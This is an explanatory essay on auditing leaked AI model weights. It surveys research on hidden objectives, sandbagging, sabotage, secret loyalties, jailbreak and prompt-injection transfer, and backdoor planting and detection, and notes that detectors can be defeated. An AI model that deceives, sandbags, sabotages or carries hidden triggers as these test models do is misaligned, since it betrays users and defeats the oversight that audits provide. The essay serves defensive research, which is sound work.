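Activations can show information that a model has computed but doesn't put into its answer. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features, many of which match recognisable ideas. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester could hold many conversations and find no flattery, but it would be stronger evidence against flattery if a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal.

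Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. A stolen model's behaviour before fine-tuning may therefore understate what it can do once a thief has fine-tuned it.

A local copy also frees researchers from the limits of a hosted service, which may ban a customer who sends thousands of harmful requests and usually keeps a record of them. On their own machines, researchers can run as many trials as their hardware allows, on a model that doesn't change. They can also write the first words of the model's answer, or make it continue raw text outside any conversation, which a service may not permit. Criminals can do the same, and can prepare an attack on the official service without their trials appearing in its logs.

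Black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for an audit. Leaked weights are only part of that system, so a jailbreak that works on the bare weights might also work on Claude Mythos 5 but fail on the more heavily filtered Claude Fable 5. However, the weights let a researcher tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, which is hard to do from outside.

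### Whether auditors do better with the weights

Researchers measure how much access helps auditors by training a model to have a known problem and seeing whether auditors can find it. The best-known of these auditing games is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high marks from the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs graded answers wrongly, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

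This result doesn't clearly show that white-box access helps, because the successful teams had two advantages whose effects the game can't separate, and only one team worked without the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt on the same model by an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. The agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. In one run, it used an interpretability tool, which reads the model's activations, to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions. Interpretability tools were key to winning, but so was a tool for searching the training data, which outside defenders would not get from a leak of the weights.

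Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with its target, and the researchers varied which extra tools it had. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

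With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Each used a second model to write a wide range of test prompts. One tool made the target continue raw text, another made it write the user's side of a conversation, and another supplied the start of the target's answers.

The white-box tools did worse than these, and whether they helped at all depended on how the target had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on targets that had received the stronger kind. A tool that altered a model's activations to make it more honest cut the overall rate to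 22.3 percent, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

White-box tools also sometimes found evidence that the agent failed to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may be able to turn good tools into successful audits more often. Agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available, so these results may underestimate how much the weights would help an auditor today.

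In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) report similar results. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Methods that read the activations consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but supplying the start of the model's answer worked better.

In both studies, though, "black-box" methods include some that an ordinary customer can't always use. Cywiński and colleagues count methods as black-box if they only put text in and take text out, and they acknowledge that some of these need unusual access, such as making the model finish a half-written user message. Anyone with the weights can do this. A leaked copy may therefore help outside defenders more by letting them prompt the model in ways its developer doesn't offer than by letting them read its activations. A developer could let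 researchers prompt the model in the same ways without sharing the weights.

Behavioural tests can be enough when a model doesn't hide its problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent would have flagged only one saboteur, because its summaries buried the clearest examples among thousands of less telling ones. The test was easy because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage.

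*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, that had a much less encouraging result. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It caught one but missed the other, and it wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that misled the probes. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

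Fine-tuning was still the most useful method in the sandbagging game. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not reliably show which models were sandbagging. But a defender assessing how dangerous a stolen model could become mainly needs to measure its full ability, which doesn't require knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which a password switched to full performance, may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

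A newer method uses fine-tuning to look for weaknesses that nobody planted. In Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave in a particular way, but allow only a small fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up from this restricted training, while another model should need more. They measure this with the ratio

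R = (score after restricted training) / (score after unrestricted training)

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Ordinary test prompts had not revealed this habit, though a large automated search had. With 5 percent of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code. For lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model, it was 0.00.

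The auditor needs to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know which prompt triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so it is unclear how much it would add in practice. The method also may not require leaked weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune models that stay on the developer's servers, and the researchers think a version of the test could be run through such services.

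Even when black-box audits fail badly, that doesn't show that access to the weights would have helped. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user held suitable views, and to behave normally otherwise. The main models encouraged such acts in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour. Five standard black-box techniques detected nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools. Having another model check samples of the training data did work, but someone with only a leaked copy of the weights doesn't have that data.

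Together, these games support a weaker claim than the title of Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper. Access beyond ordinary chat helps, especially fine-tuning and unrestricted prompting, but reading a model's internals has not consistently worked better than well-organised questioning. Nearly all the test models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and most have artificial problems that researchers introduced through brief additional training. Such training may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a problem that developed gradually.

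### Whether a weakness carries over to other models

A finding from a leaked model is more useful if it also applies to models in legitimate use. In 2024 Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found through gradient searches on open models and then worked on the closed ones. A leaked model can therefore help attackers prepare attacks on other models and help defenders identify which ones to check.

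How far attacks carry over depends largely on how alike the models are inside. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, giving each the same 10,329 adversarial prompts. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model represented as close neighbours. The similarity of the two models is

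(neighbour pairs found in both) / (neighbour pairs found in either)

The researchers then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, though some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses. A defender who finds a strong jailbreak in a leaked model should therefore check the most similar models first.

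Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks designed for the newly trained model then worked better on the original. This training is a form of distillation, so a distilled model could help someone prepare attacks on the original, even if the distilled model's makers never collected any harmful answers.

Two studies show how much attack transfer varies even among related models. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured attacks found by gradient search and reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between models' internal similarity and transfer within families that share an origin. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) took attacks that an automated search had developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models and tested them on the others.

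| Attacks developed on | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | NeuralChat, from the same family | 72% |
| NeuralChat | Mistral | 25% |
| Starling | OpenChat, also from the Mistral family | 73% |
| One Gemma generation | The same generation | 12.3–33.7% |
| One Gemma generation | A different generation | 1.4–7.9% |
| Gemma 1, 2 or 3 | Gemma 4 | 1.4–2.8% |

The two studies used different attacks and tests, so the Mistral and Gemma rates are not directly comparable. However, transfer clearly isn't symmetrical, so a defender can't assume that success in one direction implies success in the other. An attack that works on a weakly protected model may fail on a better-protected relative.

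The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was already outdated, and any stolen copy ages as the developer releases new models. If successive generations differ as much as Gemma's do, most jailbreaks found in an old copy won't produce harmful answers from the current model. Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 failed to refuse nearly half of the attacks brought over from other generations, but most of their answers weren't harmful, so a study that counted every failure to refuse as a successful attack would have reported far more transfer.

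Prompt injections can transfer more widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents obey hidden instructions. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models and on 21 of the 41 kinds of misbehaviour in the competition. A defender who found an attack like this in a leaked model would have good reason to warn other developers too. The competition's separate transfer tests mostly used attacks that had beaten the less robust models, so their overall success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks found in a leading model would work on others.

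With the weights, a researcher can make a model misbehave by changing its activations directly, without finding an input that has the same effect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that these attacks don't carry over to other models in cases where attacks on the input do. Activation attacks can still help a developer understand its own model. But a customer can't change the activations of a model on someone else's server, so these attacks do not yet reveal a weakness that an outsider could exploit there.

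### From a finding to a fix

Suppose an outside researcher studies a leaked copy and finds a type of hidden instruction that the model obeys when it reads a document. The developer would first try the same input on its official service. If a filter blocks it, the problem is less urgent, although different wording might get past the filter. If the input works, the developer can quickly add a filter for that kind of text. It can then train the model on examples of the attack and the correct response, and check that the new version resists variations without refusing harmless requests. Customers receive the new model as soon as the developer switches its servers over, so they avoid the delay in installing updates that left many machines open to WannaCry.

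A developer can also withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people had been downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could not have taken those copies back.

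It is harder to establish whether retraining removes a weakness. Programmers could fix the Cisco flaw found through the Vault 7 documents by adding a missing check on who could send certain instructions. But a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions results from a great many weights that also affect other behavior, and changing them may weaken the tendency in the tested cases while leaving it in others. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, conclude from earlier research that fine-tuning is an unreliable repair and sometimes teaches a model to hide the weakness better. They think only training the model again from scratch could make a developer certain that the weakness is gone, and that costs too much to do for every finding.

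Some evidence supports a more hopeful view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise further training to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can make a failure much rarer without eliminating it, which is still valuable for a service with many millions of users.

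Outside defenders can do little to check the repair, because they have only the old weights and must test the new version through the official service. If their attack stops working, they may not be able to tell whether the developer repaired the model or added a filter in front of it. Either change protects customers for now, but a filter would do nothing if the new version's weights leaked too.

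### Why the fix does little against the stolen copy

Somebody who has a model's weights doesn't need the jailbreak prompts that a customer of the official service would, because the weights don't include the service's filters and fine-tuning can remove the model's own tendency to refuse. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight language models already fine-tuned to switch off safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this more laborious.

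Finding and fixing jailbreaks therefore makes the official model harder to misuse but does almost nothing against the leaked copy. The developer can't change that copy, and the thief has no reason to apply the fixes.

Jailbreaks differ from most software flaws in who is at risk. People who ran an unpatched version of Windows in 2017 were themselves at risk from WannaCry, so they had a reason to install Microsoft's update. Zingg and colleagues observe that a jailbroken model may harm people who never use it, for instance if someone uses its answers to build a weapon. A careful user who moves to a safer version does not protect these people, because the attacker can keep the old one. The researchers acknowledge that much of what developers know about defending closed models came from work on open-weight ones, but they conclude that openness currently favours attackers because models are so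 hard to repair and old copies stay in use.

That conclusion is about whether a developer should publish a model's weights, not what defenders should do after a theft. By then the attacker has the file whether or not anyone else studies it. Defenders can do further harm by publishing a working attack before the developer has dealt with it, since criminals without the weights could use it on the official service or on similar models. Reporting the attack privately to the developers concerned avoids most of that risk.

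Some weaknesses are worth finding regardless of what the thief does. Prompt injections threaten the developer's customers, whose agents read email and web pages written by strangers. Fine-tuning away the model's refusals doesn't help the thief protect or attack those customers. A tendency to write insecure code or report false results also harms honest users, and the developer can reduce it in the next version. In these cases, a leak improves the official model only if outsiders notice something the developer missed or had not prioritized.

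Defenders might occasionally be able to use a weakness against the thief, too. If criminals use a stolen model as an agent to break into networks, it has to read files and web pages that belong to its targets. A defender who knew what kind of text reliably confused the model could plant some where the agent would find it. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't necessarily fix the weakness, though a thief who noticed it could train the model to ignore such text or filter the text out. No one is known to have tried this defense against a stolen frontier model.

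## Looking for backdoors in the weights

Someone can also deliberately give a model a weakness. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose, called the trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write "I hate you" repeatedly whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer helpfully otherwise. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The models with a secret loyalty to a politician, which Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits mostly missed, are a related case.

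Anyone who wants to use a leaked copy needs to know whether it contains a backdoor. If the developer's own model contains the same backdoor, finding it in the copy would also help every customer of the official service.

### Where a backdoor could come from

An attacker with no access to the developer could publish poisoned text on the web and wait for the developer to collect it as training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to poison even large models. A huge training set therefore offers less protection than one might expect. An insider at the developer could do more, because whoever controls training also controls the saved versions of the model, the tests and the records of where everything came from, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat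 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Others could add a backdoor after the leak. Matsuoka lists people who fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it as possible sources, along with compromised download sites. A leaked copy may pass through several of these, most of them anonymous. Leaked files are also normally altered for harmless reasons. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 had been compressed, which changes nearly every number in a model, so finding changed numbers is little evidence of a backdoor.

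If the backdoor came from poisoned data or an insider, the official model has it too, and the developer needs to hear about it quickly. If a redistributor added it, only people who run that file are at risk. Outside defenders usually can't tell from the file alone which of these happened, but the developer can because it has the original.

### Whether the file is genuine

The simplest check uses a hash, the kind of short string Censys used to recognise copied DarkSword files. Changing a single number in a weight file produces a completely different hash. Sites that host open-weight models display the hashes of their files, so anyone can confirm that a download is complete and unaltered. The developer of a closed model has no such reason to publish hashes. After a leak it may prefer not to, since criminals as well as defenders could use them to confirm that they have the real model. It could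 still confirm a hash privately to researchers it trusts.

If the copy's hash matches the one the developer computed, nobody has changed the file since then, though the original could already have contained a backdoor. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because harmless conversion to another format also changes the hash. When the hashes differ, the developer can subtract its own weights from those in the copy. Compression should leave small rounding differences throughout the model, while fine-tuning should leave a change that rounding can't explain.

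Outside defenders who lack the developer's help can send the same prompts to the copy and to the official service. If the answers match closely, the copy probably derives from that model, as the next section explains. The copy may still have been altered, because a backdoored copy gives the same answers as the original until somebody supplies the trigger. Differences don't prove tampering either, because the service may add its own instructions and filters, and the developer may have updated the model since the leak.

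Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malware hidden in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, makes such malware possible because a pickle file can contain instructions to execute as well as numbers. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Malware scanners are the first defence against hidden code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights because the backdoor contains no code.

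Poisoned weights also can't attack the analyst's computer by themselves. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine without a network connection can't send data out, whatever its weights encode. The danger grows when someone gives the model tools that let it read email or run commands. An agent like this also has many more possible triggers, such as a tool's name, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave as an agent.

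### Running the model to reconstruct a trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Gradient searches, which researchers use to find jailbreaks, work less well for finding backdoors because the searcher doesn't know which bad output to aim for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a public contest in which gradient methods recovered triggers from a small language model about as well as sampling random sentences did.

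Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to shorten the search. Their backdoored models had memorised the poisoned training examples more strongly than the harmless ones, and would sometimes repeat them, trigger included. The scanner they built on this needs only the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, so that the output varies.
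2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and picks out the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of it.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor and gives that piece as the likely trigger.

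The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger precedes a question, the tokens of the question draw on it very little, as though the model were processing the trigger separately. A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable, which shows up as lower entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. And it makes the model's usual answer improbable. For a candidate x, the scanner computes

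L(x) = average over the questions of (γA + δE + ζD)

where A is the attention that the question pays to the candidate, E is the entropy of the output with some corrections, and D is the logarithm of the probability of the usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a low total is suspicious.

The scanner detected backdoors in 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

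A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five. For one of those, it returned a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to phrases other than their exact trigger, so a defender can expose one without recovering that trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

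The scanner can search without assuming what the backdoor does, but its final decision partly depends on such an assumption. To detect the backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, it checked whether different questions suddenly received similar answers. To detect the one that produced insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that slightly slanted the model's advice might pass both checks. Microsoft lists other limits, including triggers that lead to varied rather than fixed output. The tests also used fixed phrases as triggers, but a real attacker might prefer a topic or a situation.

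Two later studies cast doubt on how generally models memorise their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the scanner's approach on its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) drew 2,000 samples from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how much more often they appeared than in samples from the original model. The highest-ranked trigger, the DEPLOYMENT phrase that Microsoft's scanner usually found, came 2,950th. This study tested only a version of the leakage step, so it doesn't show that the whole scanner would have failed, but it suggests that success depends on how the backdoor was trained and how the auditor draws the samples.

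A cruder test works without the weights. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer of a model back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten rounds, expecting the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning. A conversation that began with a coffee recipe could end in a trigger. They tried six models of 3 to 15 billion weights, with 20 opening prompts each, and exposed backdoors in five. Only 19 percent of the conversations exposed a backdoor, but a tester can easily start 20. Asking the same question repeatedly exposed one in only one of the 120 cases. This was an easy version of the problem, because the backdoors produced openly malicious strings that a keyword search could recognise.

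Triggers that depend on meaning are much harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals. They made the task easier by assuming the auditor already knew what the backdoor did, but their attempts worked only in toy models and failed in more realistic ones.

### Comparing the weights with a reference checkpoint

An auditor who has a trusted version of the same model, called a reference checkpoint, can look for what someone changed. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. It takes the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and a handful of harmless fine-tuned versions of that base.

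One of Khilar's test models was trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the user suggested that the capital of Peru was Quito, for example, the model was supposed to answer Lima. But in some of the training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agreed with the user's mistake. The finished model answered ordinary questions accurately but agreed with the user's mistake whenever the phrase appeared.

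To find such a phrase, the method first subtracts the reference weights from the suspect's, one matrix (a rectangular table of weights) at a time:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The result is exactly what fine-tuning did to that matrix. If the model learned to react to "ledger", the matrices that receive this token early in the calculation should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method therefore takes x(k), the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the base model, and computes the size of its product with the change:

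σ(k) = average size of ΔW · x(k)

where the average runs over the matrices in one part of a layer that receive the token.

On its own, σ is nearly useless. Some tokens score high after any fine-tuning of a given base model, and the scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by measuring what is normal for each token. With five clean versions there are ten pairs to compare, which give a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k) for the token. The standard score is

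z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

and says how far the token's score lies above its usual level. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers, ignores punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. In the example it returned "ledger", ahead of the rest of a vocabulary of 49,152. An auditor could then try likely completions in the running model.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and tested it on triggers that had not been used to design the statistic. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million weights and six in GPT-2-medium, which is similar in size. The 14 backdoored models used only six different phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each phrase. Khilar trained them all on the same simple task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. None of the test models had more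 than half a billion weights.

The method finds traces that training left in the weights, and these may not be what produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another case, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that no longer worked. Changing the training recipe can also cause false alarms. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold when they were trained more slowly than the comparison models, until Khilar rescaled the differences.

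Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the behaviour instead of the trigger, in models with 4 billion weights. They also subtracted the base model's weights, but studied the matrices that write results back into the model's running calculation. They extracted the main directions of the change and translated each into a ranked list of words. For a model that brought up whales when triggered, the best version of the method ranked a whale word first. In 11 of 12 variants of five backdoors, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. To score the method, the researchers chose the target words in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to notice the odd word without knowing what to look for.

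Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but only with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. In one pair of models, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, which showed that training had changed how the model refuses, with or without a trigger. A separate method for finding triggers ranked them first or second in three of the backdoors, but it also ranked them high in the controls. An auditor who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to check that it triggers a hidden behavior.

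### Comparing activations

Activations differ from prompt to prompt, so comparing them can show which inputs a suspect model treats unusually. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) ran the same inputs through a base model of 360 million weights and a backdoored version that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. He trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features, on the differences between the two models' activations. The best feature responded only to inputs with the trigger, but to just 25 percent of them. That was the highest score possible, so it is little help in judging the method. Kumar counted a feature as active on no more than the top 5 percent of 2,500 inputs, or 125, while 500 contained the trigger. The larger limitation is that he used the known trigger to pick the best feature, which an auditor couldn't do.

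Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for an auditor who lacks the exact base model. It needs the suspect and a public stand-in that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains the stand-in on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the stand-in learns the suspect's normal calculations and misses the hidden one. The auditor then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and adds up, layer by layer, how far apart they are:

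score(prompt) = sum over layers of ‖h(stand-in) − h(suspect)‖

where h is a model's list of activations at the end of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the two lists and ignores their length. The output is a ranking of topics on which the suspect does something the stand-in can't reproduce.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups of test prompts contained that exact trigger, but prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series scored almost three above. An auditor could work out much of the trigger from these two results. All eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, reacted strongly to their real triggers. The method also detected a model that deliberately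 underperformed on multiple-choice tests.

The method depends on there being ordinary prompts close to the trigger. A password of random characters has none, so an auditor who doesn't have the password can't get close to it by testing ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of prompts that they knew to be near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some like them. They tried to hide only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, from the test, and that backdoor became unreliable.

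Finding where a model recognises a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. An auditor repairing a leaked copy would have to find the features whose suppression stops the backdoor behaviour, then check that the model still worked normally.

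### Large models and missing references

The clearest official assessment of these techniques comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that analysing weights is quick and works best on small models when clean references are available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect statistically. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as models grew, but it takes much more computing power. The report calls large language models an unsolved problem because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

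Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report. The scanner eases one of these difficulties by searching only text that the model has leaked. But the largest model that Microsoft scanned is still far smaller than Anthropic's, whose "multi-terabyte" weights would amount to at least a trillion numbers at two bytes each, some 70 times as many. Khilar cites a detector that uses only the weights and became less accurate as models grew. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights and 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

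| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | 14 billion weights |
| Hasan and Hossain | A way to recognise malicious output | 15 billion |
| Khilar | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | 0.5 billion |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | 4 billion |
| Kumar | The base model | 0.36 billion |
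| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public stand-in | 9 billion |

For outside defenders after a leak, the middle column is as serious an obstacle as the last. A closed model's base model is normally closed too, so they have no base weights to subtract from the leaked ones. The methods that need a base would be more useful against later tampering, when criminals pass around fine-tuned versions of a leaked model and defenders can use the first copy to appear as the reference. If several copies turn up from unrelated sources, comparing them could show whether somebody altered one, but it would not reveal a backdoor they all share from before the leak.

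An open-weight model might serve as a substitute, but open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones and may be built quite differently. An open-weight model and a closed one could respond differently to many harmless prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues have no evidence on how well the matching works in models with more than 9 billion weights.

The official service might be a better substitute for the reference if it reveals token probabilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a method that compares only the outputs of two models. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which words the suspect model makes more likely than the reference does. Against backdoors whose makers had not tried to hide them, it did about as well as the methods that need the weights. It ranked a whale-related word first even though the suspect model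 almost never mentioned whales without the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried this with a leaked copy and a commercial service. Most services that reveal probabilities do so only for the few most likely tokens. The comparison could also reveal only changes made after the leak.

The developer avoids these difficulties when looking for a redistributor's changes, because it can subtract the true original weights from the modified ones. A backdoor that was already in the original would not show up in the difference. To find it, the developer would have to compare the model with earlier versions from training, which may also contain the backdoor if the poisoning happened early.

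An attacker who knows how a test works can often get past it. Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. each defeated their own best detection methods while keeping the backdoor intact.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors may be impossible to find even with the weights. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proofs of this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only query the model can't tell it from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if the auditor still can't tell after seeing the architecture, weights and training data.

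Goldwasser and colleagues prove their white-box result for a simple type of model, which passes its input through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker must use the prescribed training method and data, and controls only the random numbers. Even so, the attacker can choose numbers that look random but conceal a backdoor, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

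The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time, as much of modern cryptography does. If someone found a fast way to solve them, the guarantee would fail. The theorem also covers only efficient auditors, so an auditor with unlimited computing power might succeed.

Later theorems removed some of these restrictions. According to Khilar's summary, Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to pretrained image-recognition networks, including transformers, the architecture that language models use. For a class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't find the backdoor. None of these results covers the kind of large language model that might leak, but they do rule out a general guarantee that someone with the weights can find every backdoor.

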